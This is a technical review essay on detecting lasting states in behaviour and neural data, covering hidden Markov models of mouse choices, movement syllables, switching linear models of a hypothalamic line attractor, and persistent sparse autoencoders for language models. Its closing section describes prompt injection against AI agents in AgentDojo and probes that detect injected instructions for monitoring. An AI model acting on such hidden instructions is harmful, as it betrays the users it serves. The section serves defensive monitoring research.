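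These spells are unlikely to come from the input, because the team used only the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side. The mice could have carried over habits from later trials, when one side was more likely for long blocks, but four mice that had never experienced such blocks gave similar results.

The prior did not create the spells either, because it added only one pseudo-count to each entry of the transition matrix, too few to matter with thousands of trials. The similarity between mice is less impressive than it looks, because the team started each mouse's fit from the same solution, obtained by pooling data from all the mice.

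The model still detects brief spells poorly. Suppose a left-biased mouse is correct on 95% of left patterns and 25% of right ones, while an engaged mouse is correct on 90% of both. Each biased trial then supplies, on average, about 0.6 nats of evidence for the biased state. With the switching rates implied by the median times, a biased spell has to last about 12 trials to offset the prior penalty for switching, which is roughly the average length of such a spell. A plot of the most probable states will therefore miss many short spells. Ashwood and colleagues avoided some of this error by calculating average state durations from the transition matrix instead of counting labelled segments.

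### Sudden switches or a drifting rule

A mouse's attention might also fade and recover gradually, in which case the HMM would cut a smooth change into pieces. Ashwood and colleagues therefore compared their model with PsyTrack, a method by Nicholas Roy and colleagues. PsyTrack uses the same equation for each choice, but it has no states, and every weight follows a random walk from trial to trial. It also has a persistence prior, but that prior favours slow drift rather than long flat stretches.

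PsyTrack cannot predict a whole session it was not fitted to, so the team held out 20% of the trials within sessions. The three-state HMM predicted these trials better than PsyTrack did for all 37 mice. It also predicted better on the other mouse data the team analysed, including data from 15 mice that judged how fast a light was flashing.

They then checked the comparison on simulated mice. When the simulated mice switched between discrete rules, the HMM did better, as it should. When the weights drifted smoothly, the two models tied. PsyTrack should have done better on data with no discrete states, so the tie suggests that the comparison is biased towards the HMM. Even so, if the real mice's weights had drifted as in the simulation, the models should have tied, and instead the HMM did clearly better. This is some of the best behavioural evidence for discrete states, because the test includes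 a competing continuous model fitted to the same animals.

The result depends on how the simulated weights drifted. The team took the speed and size of the drift from PsyTrack's fits, and a random walk with small steps tends to smooth over rapid changes. Simulating weights that drift faster, or that alternate between slow and fast drift, would be a harder test. The number of states is also uncertain. The fit kept improving slightly with four and five states, and the fourth mostly split the engaged state into two versions with different biases. An extra state could be real, but a bias that drifts within one state would produce the same split.

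The evidence is weaker for people. In a moving-dot task, a model with two or three states fitted 24 of 27 participants better than the lapse model did. In the two-state model, participants paid attention to the dots in both states, which differed mainly in which answer they favoured. A bias that drifted slowly from one side to the other could produce the same two states, and the comparisons with PsyTrack that Ashwood and colleagues describe are for mice.

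### Checking strategy states against other measurements

Ashwood and colleagues also looked at response times, which their model did not use. The times differed between engaged and biased states in all 37 mice, and the slowest responses came in the biased states. This may be weaker support for the states than it seems, because people and monkeys are slower when they make mistakes, and the model identifies biased states largely by their mistakes. Suppose a correct choice always takes one second and an error two. The average would be 1.1 seconds in a state with 90% accuracy and 1.4 seconds in a state with 60%, even if the labels had no other connection to speed. Comparing only correct choices of equal difficulty would remove this problem.

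A less prominent result from the flashing-light task is more convincing. The mice gave no answer on 21% of trials. The team treated these trials as missing data, so they inferred the state on each one entirely from the choices before and after it. Missed trials were 3.2% more common outside the engaged state. The difference is small, but it shows that neighbouring choices help predict whether a mouse will respond, which independent lapses would not explain. A slowly drifting level of engagement could explain it just as well as discrete states.

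*Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links performance states in mice to their arousal and to movements that the task did not require. The mice stood on a running wheel and judged sounds or images, with long pauses between trials so that the response to one trial would not affect the next. Body measurements are a good outside check on the states because they do not come from the same model of choices. But arousal and HMM states both change slowly, so they could match by chance. Comparing the states with arousal from a different session of the same length would show how close a match to expect by chance.

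Agreement between two state models is less informative. In rats, *Diurnal rhythms of choice* compares the model of choice rules with an HMM whose states are different versions of a drift-diffusion (accumulation-to-bound) model. The two sets of states overlapped more than expected by chance in every animal, and the models predicted choices about equally well, so the states do not depend much on the exact equation for a choice. But both models assume discrete, lasting states, so they would probably divide a smooth change in behaviour at similar points.

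The strongest check would be to disturb the brain and see whether the effect depends on the state, as in taste cortex. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* cites earlier work in which mice relied on different neural circuits in different states. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* uses an HMM to find stretches of good performance while a laser inhibits one of two pathways through the striatum. But the laser's status is an input to the model's choice rule, and each state has its own weight for it, so the model can create a state because the laser had a larger effect on some trials. That is reasonable for describing the data, but the difference in the laser's effect is then no longer an independent check. For an independent check, an analyst could find the states from trials without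 the laser and then compare the laser's effects across them.

### Movement syllables and the stickiness setting

Video of a moving animal has many frames per second, compared with one choice per trial, and it is far less obvious how long a segment should be. MoSeq (Motion Sequencing) divides the movements of a freely moving mouse into short, recurring pieces called syllables, such as a turn or a rear. It compresses each frame into a few numbers and fits a sticky HMM to them. Each state has its own autoregressive rule for how the body's position changes from frame to frame, so the animal can move within a state.

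The stickiness parameter, κ, largely sets how long syllables last. In the original method, κ was chosen so that syllable durations matched the intervals between change points found separately in the same video. Keypoint-MoSeq, a later version, works from tracked points on the body, such as the nose and the base of the tail. Its users choose a target duration, commonly around 400 milliseconds for mice, and adjust κ until the median syllable is about that long.

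At 30 frames per second, 400 milliseconds is 12 frames. If durations are geometric, a median of 12 frames requires a self-transition probability of 0.944. Suppose the data alone would give 0.9, for a median of about seven frames. If the data contain 100,000 transitions from one state, including self-transitions, raising the probability to 0.944 would take nearly 80,000 pseudo-counts for staying in that state. This is only a rough guide, because changing κ also changes the labels. The prior here is much stronger than in the models of reasoning and of mouse choices, which a handful of pseudo-counts barely affected.

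A researcher who sets a target duration of 400 milliseconds therefore cannot present that duration as a discovery about mice. The same choice determines the number of syllables per minute, and it can change the number of distinct syllables and the transition probabilities. The match between the original method's durations and those between change points has the same limitation, because the developers set κ to produce it. Individual boundaries could still have fallen at different times, so a match there is more informative, although both methods used the same video.

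Other results depend less on the choice of κ. The same κ applies to every syllable, so it does not determine which syllables last longer. It also does not determine whether a drug makes a syllable more common, provided that the same model labels the treated and untreated mice. Running the analysis with target durations of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds would show which of these results hold at all three.

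More stickiness is also a crude way to deal with measurement errors. Software that tracks points on the body makes small errors from frame to frame, and a simple HMM can label this jitter as rapid switching between syllables. Raising κ removes these false switches, but it also removes brief real movements. Keypoint-MoSeq estimates the tracking errors separately from the body's position, so it does not have to rely on κ alone to suppress them.

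Researchers have also tested syllables by triggering the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. The mouse then used that syllable more often, which would not happen if the method had produced the label from noise. However, a rat can also learn to run faster than some arbitrary speed if a trainer rewards it for doing so, although running speed has no natural boundary there. Reinforcement therefore shows that the mouse can repeat the movement, but not whether the movement has a definite beginning and end.

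## Switching linear models of neural populations

MoSeq gives each syllable its own rule for how the mouse's body moves from frame to frame. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) similarly gives each discrete state of neural activity its own rule, but the rule applies to a few hidden continuous variables inferred from many neurons. Persistence can therefore come from a discrete state that lasts or a continuous variable that decays slowly. Researchers have tested for the slow variable in the mouse hypothalamus by perturbing selected neurons and checking whether the activity stayed where the perturbation had moved it.

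### The model and its recurrent version

At each time step, an SLDS is in one of K discrete states. A vector x of continuous variables follows that state's linear rule, and the recorded activity y is a noisy linear function of x:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + b + noise

yₜ = Cxₜ + d + noise

Each discrete state has its own A and b, while all states usually share C and d. In an ordinary SLDS the discrete states follow a Markov chain, as in an HMM, so the chance of a switch doesn't depend on x. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2010) gave this model a prior like the one in their sticky HMM.

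In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) use a logistic regression on the current x to set the probability of each next state, so their recurrent SLDS can learn that a system changes its behaviour when it crosses a threshold. They simulated a point that circles an oval track under four rules. The ordinary and recurrent SLDS can both recover the four states, but when the researchers generated new data from the fitted models, the ordinary SLDS left each state at random times and the recurrent one produced regular laps.

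With recurrence, the discrete state lasts whenever x moves slowly and stays on one side of a boundary, so a long segment is not separate evidence of persistence. A clean boundary also doesn't show that the system switched between discrete states. Linderman and colleagues fitted the model to the Lorenz attractor, which is defined by three smooth equations and has no discrete states. Its path loops around one centre for a while and then around another. The model returned two states, one for each centre, and located the switches even in a stretch where the researchers had hidden the data. *Latent neural population dynamics underlying breathing, opioid-induced respiratory depression and gasping* similarly uses a two-state model to approximate one nonlinear system.

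### From spikes to two labelled regimes

In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) recorded from the motor cortex of two people with spinal cord injuries who moved a cursor by attempting to move. The team produced quick and sustained movements by changing how strongly neural activity drove the cursor. In one participant, quick movements averaged 0.43 seconds and sustained movements averaged 1.91 seconds.

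To fit a switching linear model, researchers first convert spikes to firing rates in short time bins. In Linderman and colleagues' procedure, factor analysis or a form of PCA then compresses the rates into a few continuous variables. An HMM with an autoregressive rule for each state gives initial estimates of the segments and their dynamics, and logistic regressions give initial boundaries between states. The algorithm then refines all of these together, so the final segments can depend on where the HMM first placed them.

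Yin and colleagues used a switching model with three continuous variables and two discrete states. Most trials started in one state, then switched to the other and stayed there. The switch came after a similar time in quick and sustained movements. The team called the first state transient because neural activity changed quickly in it, and the second steady because activity changed slowly. Neural speed, measured without the switching model, showed the same pattern. It rose sharply at the start of a movement, then dropped by about 92% while the movement continued.

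That drop supports the labels but not a sudden switch, because a single linear variable settling towards a resting point also loses 92% of its speed in about 2.5 time constants. Yin and colleagues found that predictive performance depended mainly on the number of continuous variables, not discrete states. With three or more discrete states, the labels became sporadic and no longer followed a stable order across trials. The evidence for a second regime is somewhat better in monkeys making reaching movements. *Unsupervised learning of stationary and switching dynamical system models from Poisson observations* reports that a model with two regimes decoded behaviour 8% better than a single linear system, although a smooth nonlinear model might have done as well.

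### How long a slow direction lasts

Within one discrete state, the matrix A determines what happens to a push. Along certain directions, it simply multiplies the push by a number λ (an eigenvalue of A) at every step. The time constant τ is the time the push takes to shrink to 37% of its original size:

τ = −Δt/ln(λ)

Here Δt is the length of a time bin. The table uses bins of 0.1 seconds.

| λ | Time constant | Push left after 20 s | Push left after 60 s |
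|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 s | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0.998 | 50 s | 67% | 30% |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 82% | 55% |
| 0.9995 | 200 s | 90% | 74% |

A discrete state with a self-transition probability of 0.999 also lasts 100 seconds on average. But if activity decays quickly along every direction within that state, only a push large enough to cause a switch has a lasting effect, as with the barriers in the decision models. Along a slow direction, by contrast, activity can rest at any level.

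Time constants of 10 and 100 seconds differ by only 0.009 in λ, and researchers cannot always estimate λ that precisely from recordings of ordinary length. Suppose a researcher observes one variable for five minutes without measurement noise. The standard error of λ is roughly √((1 − λ²)/N), where N is the number of bins. For λ = 0.999 and N = 3,000, this is 0.0008, so values within one standard error correspond to time constants from 55 to more than 500 seconds. The range within two standard errors includes λ = 1, which means no decay.

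The usual estimate of λ is also biased downwards. A random walk has λ = 1 and never decays, but a regression with a fitted constant gives an average estimate of about 0.998 over 3,000 steps, which corresponds to a time constant of roughly 55 seconds. Slow drift from any source can therefore look like a leaky memory with a time constant of about a minute.

### Smoothing the boundaries

Hard boundaries cause a different problem. They can make the method create many short segments instead of a few long ones. Suppose activity to the left of a boundary at 0 moves right at one unit per second, and activity to the right moves left at the same speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a path that starts at 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, switching state at every step. If the two rules blend smoothly, they cancel at the boundary and activity comes to rest there.

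*Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this artefact in simulated recordings from 50 neurons. The true dynamics rotated clockwise on one side of a boundary and anticlockwise on the other, with a smooth transition between them. Near the boundary, the recurrent SLDS jumped back and forth between the two rotations.

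Their alternative uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to describe how activity changes at each point. Its prior favours a linear rule in each region and blends the rules between regions using weights that add up to one. A parameter learned from the data sets the width of the blend, and a value near zero makes the boundaries between regions sharp again.

The result is a distribution over possible dynamics, so the researchers can calculate the probability that activity is nearly still at any point. The ordinary fitting methods for the recurrent SLDS return one best set of rules without these probabilities. The probabilities still depend on how many regions and dimensions the analyst chose and on how slow activity must be to count as "nearly still". Hu and colleagues also warn that their approximation tends to underestimate uncertainty.

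### An aggressive state in the hypothalamus

A line attractor is a line of resting points. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, while activity pushed along the line stays at its new position. In an approximate line attractor, activity slowly drifts from its new position.

In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) found evidence of such an attractor in the VMHvl, a part of the hypothalamus where stimulation can make a mouse attack. They used calcium imaging recordings, in which active neurons glow more brightly, from male mice that met an intruder. For their main analysis, they fitted a recurrent SLDS to the data from each of six mice. Each model had three or four discrete states and seven or eight continuous dimensions.

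Attacks were most likely in one discrete state. Its segments lasted 79.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for a bout of attack, so the state continued through pauses in the fighting. Within this state, one direction had a much longer time constant than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, activity along this direction averaged 0.30 during sniffing, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. The claim that the region tracks the intensity of aggression depends on this slow direction, because a discrete state alone can't represent different levels of intensity.

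The paper's abstract gives the slow time constant as more than 50 seconds, and its results section gives an estimate of over 100 seconds. At 15 frames per second, these correspond to λ = 0.9987 and λ = 0.9993. Encounters between males lasted about five minutes on average, so the random-walk calculation is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

The best evidence that the method did not create the slow direction is that the same kind of model, fitted to a neighbouring region, the MPOA, had no dominant slow direction during either mating or aggression. Nair and colleagues also report much higher "line attractor scores" in the VMHvl than in the MPOA. The score was above zero in every VMHvl mouse, but that means little by itself, because the score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest and so cannot be negative.

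The persistence could still come from the intruder. If an unmeasured smell or sound stays strong for a minute, a model that lacks this input can fit the data by raising λ. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) gives an example from a simulated zebrafish, where the true wiring is known. One of its high-scoring models replaced the processing of sensory input with a spurious internal memory. A model that was also given a map of which connections existed recovered the right mechanism.

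Nair and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. After they removed the intruder, activity stayed high and then decayed over tens of seconds. When a second intruder arrived, activity jumped away from the line and soon returned to nearly the same point. But traces of the first intruder may have remained in the cage, and the second intruder provided similar input.

Mice with longer time constants also spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77 in 14 mice). This could mean that a more stable internal state makes a mouse more aggressive, or that longer fights keep the input high for longer and so raise the fitted time constant. According to the paper, a definitive test requires perturbing the neurons.

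Hu and colleagues fitted their smoother model to the recording from one of these mice and found a region of probable slow points in roughly the same place as the original line. The line is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of hard boundaries. Because the recording was the same, their result doesn't show whether the neurons or the intruder kept activity there.

### Pushing activity along the line

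In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) ran that test. Because a mouse with its head fixed under a microscope cannot fight, they had it watch other mice fight, which produced similar dynamics in the VMHvl. They fitted a recurrent SLDS with two continuous dimensions, one slow and one fast, and chose five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the dimensions. They then removed the other mice and activated those five neurons in darkness with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart.

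When they stimulated neurons from the slow dimension in eight mice, activity rose with each pulse and decayed too slowly to return to its starting level before the next one. When they stimulated neurons from the fast dimension in seven mice, activity along that dimension returned to baseline between pulses. In the most informative test, they first pushed activity along the line and then stimulated the fast neurons. Activity briefly left the line, then returned to the position set by the first push, not to the original baseline.

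These results provide evidence that the fit could not, because the experimenters chose the times of the pulses and no fight was going on to keep activity high. Before the pulses began, the fitted model also predicted different outcomes for the two groups of neurons. Smoothing cannot explain this difference, because the analysis treated both groups alike. Peculiarities of individual cells are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other slow-dimension neurons accumulated the pulses too, even when the team excluded every cell within 50 micrometres of a target.

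The control with randomly chosen neurons is weaker because Vinograd and colleagues picked neurons with no weight in either dimension, so activating them could not directly change the measured position. It does show that these neurons did not strongly excite the neurons that have weight in those dimensions. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, which studies a proposed line attractor in another brain region, the habenula, explains why a push in a random direction should have almost no lasting effect. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one along which the attractor accumulates input.

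Time constants of 10 and 50 seconds are easy to tell apart after a 20-second gap, but time constants of 100 and 200 seconds would leave 82% and 90% of a push, a small difference in noisy data. The accumulation levelled off after the third pulse. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the line has a limited length, but a leak would also contribute. With a time constant of 50 seconds, four equal pulses would raise the level remaining after each gap by 0.67, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 of a pulse.

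### What sustains the activity

The team next stimulated single neurons to measure how strongly slow-dimension neurons excited one another. Across eight mice, this strength correlated closely with the time constant from the earlier session, when the mice watched fights (r² = 0.87), but not with how fast activity had climbed during that session (r² = 0.01). The slow decay therefore seems to be internal persistence that depends on connections among these neurons, while the climb in the same curve may be driven by input from elsewhere in the brain.

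Their simulations suggest that the connections are slow. In a network of excitatory neurons, the network's time constant is the synaptic time constant divided by 1 − g, where g measures how strongly activity feeds back on itself. With a synaptic time constant of 0.1 seconds, the network needs g = 0.999 to hold activity for 100 seconds, and lowering g to 0.998 halves that time. With a synaptic time constant of 20 seconds, g = 0.8 is enough, and lowering it by 0.001 makes almost no difference. The researchers propose that slow chemical messengers such as neuropeptides carry the signal. Some of the persistence would then come from the chemistry of each connection rather than from a loop of firing neurons.

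The experiment doesn't fully establish that the resting points form a continuous line, because several discrete levels close together could also produce a staircase of responses. Vinograd and colleagues found that the response scaled with laser power, which favours a continuum, but a finer series of pushes would test this better. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* examines the problem with simulated systems that have one resting point, a line of them, or two separate wells. A linear model fitted to the two wells merged them into a single resting point, even with data from perturbations. In further simulations of the two-well system, pulses of fixed strength at regular intervals were the least informative, and varying their strength helped most. A model's accuracy in reconstructing the recordings was a poor guide to whether its dynamics were right,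 because accuracy stayed near its maximum even when they were wrong.

A related result in females makes a fixed property of the cells or the method a less likely explanation. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports an approximate line attractor in VMHvl neurons that control sexual receptivity. The attractor appears and disappears over the oestrous cycle, whereas an artefact of the calcium signal should be present every day. However, behaviour also changes over the cycle, so the input from the male may differ between days.

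Calling the state "aggressive" requires separate evidence. Stimulating the slow neurons in the head-fixed mice moved activity along the line but caused no obvious change in behaviour. Earlier experiments show that activating larger numbers of VMHvl neurons can provoke an attack, and activity moves along the line as natural fights escalate. A direct test would be to stimulate the same few neurons in a mouse that is free to fight and measure whether it attacks sooner during the following minute.

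## Persistence in sparse autoencoder features

Most of the methods described so far can make states look longer than they are, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make them look shorter because it treats every token separately. A property that holds for a whole passage may appear as a feature that turns on and off repeatedly. Three recent designs add persistence to SAEs to correct this. They find features that change more slowly, but some of that slowness comes from the designs themselves, and much of the rest could come from text that stays on one subject.

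### Why ordinary features flicker

An SAE converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and σ keeps only the strongest features. A typical SAE in this research has 16,384 features and keeps about 20 per token.

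Training minimises the squared error of x̂, subject to a penalty or limit on the number of active features. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to finding the most probable features under a prior. The penalties add up over tokens, and adding log probabilities means multiplying probabilities, so the prior is

P(f₁, …, f_T) = P(f₁) × … × P(f_T)

Under this prior, the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next, as in an HMM that draws each state independently of the last.

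A feature can still stay active across tokens, because each activation contains information about earlier text. But nothing in the method keeps a feature on through a token where the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a feature for cooking ranks among the 20 strongest at 70% of the tokens in a 200-token recipe, and drops out at random when more specific features outrank it. The SAE will then return about 42 separate stretches of "cooking", averaging 3.3 tokens each.

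Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE with low error must use different features for some pairs of nearby activations if activations in that region vary in m independent directions and the SAE can use only K features at a time, with K smaller than m. While the same K features stay active, the reconstructions vary in at most K directions, so they miss part of the variation. For example, if activations vary equally in 30 directions, any fixed set of 20 features captures at most two thirds of the variation.

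The proposition does not involve time, so it predicts flicker only where successive tokens have nearby activations. It also matters only where the local variation is larger than the SAE's reconstruction error, which is about 27% of the variance for ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

Lubana and colleagues argue that the limit matters more later in a document, because the effective number of directions rises steadily with position. But they measure this number across many documents at the same position, so it reflects how much documents differ. The number of directions near a single activation could grow more slowly, or not at all.

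### How much the context explains

Lubana and colleagues use two surrogates to show that activations are non-stationary. The first shuffles the activations within each document, which makes the number of directions nearly constant across positions. The second replaces the similarity between each pair of tokens with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. It is the same at every position by construction, so it illustrates stationarity but doesn't show how much variation to expect by chance. The real similarities clearly depend on position, which is good evidence that the statistics change over a document but has no bearing on whether they change in steps.

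They find the weighted sum of preceding activations closest to the current activation, then measure how much of the variance across documents these sums reproduce. With 500 tokens of context, the sums explain up to 80% of the variance.

They plot their curves with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters because even 500 unrelated vectors can explain much of the variance in activations. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. If activations varied equally in all of them, 500 unrelated vectors would explain 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the figure. If they varied equally in only 625 directions, 500 unrelated activations would explain the full 80%. A strict baseline would therefore use 500 activations from other documents, and only the excess over that baseline would measure the effect of a document's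 own context.

### A loss that pulls neighbours together

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the assumption that meaning stays stable over nearby tokens while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20% of the features for "high-level" information. These features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the other 80% help with what is left. A contrastive loss then applies to the high-level features only. For token i, it is

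−ln[exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′))]

Here zᵢ contains the token's high-level features, zᵢ′ contains those of the token before it, and s is their cosine similarity. The sum runs over all pairs in a training batch. A second term swaps the roles of the two tokens.

The denominator prevents the model from minimising the loss by giving every token the same features. In a batch of 2,048 pairs, that would give a loss of ln 2,048, or 7.6. The loss falls to 6.6 if each token matches its neighbour perfectly and has nothing in common with the rest of the batch. The loss is therefore lower when features agree within a text and differ between texts.

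Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. The loss makes high-level features smoother, so finding smoother features shows only that the training worked. The clustering of tokens from the same exam question is almost as predictable from the loss.

Recovering a question's subject is a better test, because the temporal SAEs could easily have failed it. Training used no subject labels, and if two questions on the same subject landed in the same batch, the loss pushed their features apart. The team used MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and trained probes on 1 to 20 features at a time. The temporal SAEs recovered the subject significantly better than ordinary ones, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

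The team also joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active features changed at the joins and stayed fairly steady between them, while an ordinary SAE's features varied almost from token to token. The experimenters chose where to put the joins, so the joins provide an outside check on the boundaries. But the text stays on one subject between joins, so the steady stretches don't show that the language model was maintaining a persistent state.

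### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues propose a different remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, which divides each activation in two:

x = Dz_p + Dz_n

D is a shared dictionary of directions. An attention layer computes the "predictable" code z_p as a weighted average over earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE step then computes the "novel" code z_n from the remainder, x − Dz_p. Only z_n has to be sparse and independent over time, and the team notes that this independence is still an assumption.

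The name "predictable" is slightly misleading, because a true forecast of x would not use x. Here the current activation, x, helps to choose the weights on earlier tokens, so z_p is the part of x that can be reconstructed from those tokens once x is known.

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as an ordinary SAE. The predictable part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's size, which they see as consistent with the 80% from their context analysis, although the two figures measure different things. On its own, the predictable part explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. A large component that barely changes from token to token would also supply much of the reconstruction's size but explain little of the variance.

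The split also depends on training, so the data alone do not determine how much of an activation counts as slow. The predictable part explained 40% of the variance in web text when the team trained it alone, but 17% in the full method, where the two parts compete to explain the same activation. In some runs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the novel part dominated until the team changed how it enforced sparsity. On a later layer of Llama, the predictable part did not dominate as it usually does.

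z_p is an average over earlier tokens, so its smooth path through a story or conversation is largely a consequence of the design. Its match with events in stories is more interesting. The team had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear event boundaries and label the events. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events, while ordinary SAE features showed little similarity within or between events.

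The distance between tokens could explain some of this. In a 150-token story with five equal events, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, and two from different events are about 60 apart. A code that drifted smoothly and ignored events would therefore also be more similar within events than between them. Comparing equally distant pairs with and without a boundary between them would control for this.

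In their most direct test, the researchers assigned nine arbitrary words to the squares of a 3 × 3 grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk over them. Gemma learned to predict neighbouring squares. The researchers then replaced part of the last token's representation with the corresponding part for another square. Replacing the predictable code moved the predictions to the new square's neighbours for four of the nine squares, and replacing the novel code also worked for two of those four. Replacing ordinary SAE features had essentially no such effect. This is evidence that z_p captures context that Gemma uses, but not that it captures a lasting state, because the position on the grid changes with every word.

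### Learning how fast each feature fades

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* takes a simpler approach. The SAE computes sparse feature strengths a for each token as usual, but rebuilds the activation from a running value h. For each feature,

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

This is an exponential average in which each feature learns its own λ between 0 and 0.999. The team trained it on about 500 million tokens from the Pile, in 256-token sequences, using the same two language models as Bhalla and colleagues.

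Training can push λ to almost zero, so the data partly determine how strong this persistence prior is. The learned value is low for most features. In Pythia 160M the median is about 0.13, and 95% of features are below about 0.44. When all the features shared one λ, it settled at 0.04, which is almost no memory. Starting λ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 had little effect on its final value. Larger models tended to have slower features, with a median λ of 0.34 in Pythia 12B.

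The slowest Gemma features respond to subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict. The fastest respond to local patterns, such as the word "In" at the start of a sentence. Training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, so it did not guarantee this ordering.

The persistent SAE reconstructed Gemma's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, explaining 72.5% of the variance compared with 72.9%. But it could use more values, because about 560 features per token still had some strength left over from earlier tokens. When the researchers limited each SAE to its 20 largest values, the persistent SAE explained 68.9% of the variance and the ordinary SAE explained 71.7%.

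The smoothness of the slow features comes from the averaging, as the paper acknowledges. On the paper's measure of sudden changes, where lower is smoother, the running values (h) of the slowest 1% of Gemma features score 0.034. Their token-by-token strengths (a) score 0.263, which is less smooth than ordinary SAE features, at 0.13 to 0.15.

### Persistence in features trained without it

The same team also looked for persistence in ordinary SAEs, where no part of the method favours it. They projected each activation onto a feature's direction and asked how much of the projection's rise remained τ tokens after the feature switched on:

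R(τ) = (average projection τ tokens later − overall average) / (average projection when on − overall average)

A value of 1 means the rise has not faded at all. In Pythia, the median across features was 0.62 after one token, 0.16 after 64 and 0.10 after 512. In Gemma it was still 0.04 after 512. As a control, the team built texts in which neighbouring sentences always came from different documents. Persistence in these texts fell to about zero at long distances.

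This is the best evidence that SAE features persist without help from the tool. But splicing changes both the text and what the model could carry forward. A natural document usually stays on one subject, so the current sentence alone could reactivate the feature, as in the house-fire example. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers would have to keep the later sentences fixed and change only the earlier ones, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their sentence about a party.

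These figures also help explain why the learned values of λ are so low. Persistence falls quickly at first but has a long tail, and a single exponential cannot fit both. A λ that matched the drop to 0.62 after one token would leave practically nothing after 64. Keeping 0.16 after 64 tokens would take a λ of 0.97, and keeping 0.10 after 512 would take 0.995.

In a second test, the team checked whether earlier features help to reconstruct later activations. They left the ordinary SAE unchanged and added a correction based on the features from τ tokens earlier, with one weight per feature. They fitted the weights on 200 documents and tested them on 100 others.

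| | Error removed, 1 token back | Error removed, further back |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.89% | 0.22% (32 tokens) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40% | 0.02% (16 tokens) |

When the features came from spliced text, the correction slightly increased the error. The gains are therefore real, because random structure would not have carried over to new documents. But they are tiny, because an activation already contains most of what the model has kept from earlier text, and an SAE's memory can add little to that.

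### Known changes of subject

To see whether slow features follow the subject of a text, the team joined four sentences, each from a different MMLU subject, and compared the features at every pair of tokens after subtracting the average over the whole sequence. The running values of the slowest 1% of features were similar within a sentence and dissimilar between sentences, with a gap of 0.57 in average similarity. The gap was 0.14 for the high-level features of a temporal SAE and only 0.03 for the slow features' own token-by-token strengths. The team concludes that averaging turns weak local signals into a record of the subject.

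Averaging would produce most of this pattern from noise. If each sentence has 25 tokens and every feature is independent noise with λ = 0.92, the running values have an average similarity of about 0.41 within sentences and −0.15 between them. That is a gap of 0.56, even though the noise contains no subjects. With λ = 0.85, the gap is still 0.36. It arises because nearby tokens share most of their averaged inputs, and subtracting the overall average makes the similarity between distant tokens negative.

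Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing two continuations of the same text. After a 256-token segment on one subject, the team added a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each feature active in the first segment, they measured the activity of its "partners", the eight other features that most often activate near it. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features matched for λ and frequency showed no difference. The features therefore track subjects, but the second document contains new evidence of its subject throughout, so the result is evidence of recognition rather than memory.

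### A prompt injection 350 tokens later

The most striking claim in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* is about security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent will read. The agent may not act on them and cause damage until much later, so a lasting signal would be useful for monitoring.

The researchers used records of Llama 3.3 70B acting as an agent in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel and office tasks. They compared clean runs with runs in which the agent encountered an injection but did not do what the attacker wanted. They left out successful attacks, so the monitor could not simply spot a suspicious bank transfer.

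The team then ran Gemma 2 2B on the records as an outside monitor. They trained probes at the last token of the untrusted text, where token-level features identified injections with 94% to 97% accuracy. When they applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later without retraining, the accuracy of token-level features fell towards chance, while the slowest 1% of persistent features (164 features) remained informative.

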